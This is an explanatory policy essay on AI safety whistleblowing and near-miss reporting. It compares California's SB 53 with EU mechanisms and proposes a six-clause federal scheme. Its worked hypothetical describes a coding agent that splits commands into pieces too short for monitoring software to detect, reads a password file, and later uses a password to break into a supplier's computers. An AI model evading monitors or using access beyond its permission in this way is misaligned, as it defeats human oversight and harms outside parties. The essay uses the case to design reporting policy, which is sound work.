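SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second ground is valuable because it can apply even when the developer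 has no incident to report. For example, an employee who knew that thieves had copied a model's weights might be able to use it before anyone was hurt.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers see the disclosures every quarter, except any that accuse them personally. An employee who faces retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues.

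The main gap is who counts as a covered employee. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety may see a near miss first, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

In the EU, people can report anonymously through the AI Office's whistleblower tool and answer the office's follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, but only for reporting breaches, so it may not protect someone who reports a near miss that broke no rule. Someone working in San Francisco for an American developer would find it hard to rely on European employment protections.

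### A two-channel scheme for one near miss

A federal law that combined the better features of these statutes might contain six clauses:

1. A developer must tell the regulator within 72 hours of reasonably believing that someone has copied a frontier model's weights without permission, that a model has entered an outside computer system without permission, or that a model has contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also tell the owner of any system the model entered.
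2. A developer or employee may report any other safety concern to a reporting centre that has no enforcement powers.
3. No authority may use a report to the centre, or notes written solely to prepare it, against the developer. Original logs and messages remain open to subpoena.
4. The centre may issue technical warnings without the developer's name. It may identify the developer only to prevent an imminent threat to life, and only to an authority that can act on the threat.
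5. A report to the centre does not satisfy the duty in clause 1, and a knowingly false report has no protection.
6. A developer may not punish an employee for using either channel.

Suppose that on Monday 3 May 2027 an engineer discovers that a coding agent has been breaking its commands into pieces too short for the company's monitoring software to recognise. Over the weekend the agent read a file of passwords this way, but it did not use the passwords. Several other developers use the same monitoring software. Clause 1 does not apply, so the developer can choose whether to report.

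| When | Who learns of it | What they learn | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 3 May | The developer's safety staff | Everything in the logs | Repair the monitoring and decide whether to report |
| Tuesday 4 May | The reporting centre | The developer's name, the trick and the software involved | Ask questions and prepare a warning |
| Thursday 6 May | Other developers and the software's maker | The trick, without the developer's name | Test and repair their own monitoring |
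| Thursday 6 May | The regulator | The same anonymous warning | Ask all developers whether they have made the repair |
| July | The public | The number of similar near misses that quarter | Judge whether the problem is growing |

The regulator could defeat the scheme by asking every developer whether the warning was about its agent, so clause 3 would need to forbid that question too.

Suppose that at noon on Wednesday the engineer finds that the agent did use one password, to enter a supplier's computers. Clause 1 now applies, and the developer has until noon on Saturday 8 May to tell the regulator and the supplier. The regulator can demand the logs and use them to seek a penalty. It cannot use Tuesday's report to the centre, but the logs record the same events. If the developer says nothing, an employee can tell the regulator, which can then demand the records and fine the developer for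 the missed report.

Rivals might still guess which company had the near miss. The centre could make guessing harder by waiting until a second developer reported the same trick, but agents at other companies could be using it in the meantime.
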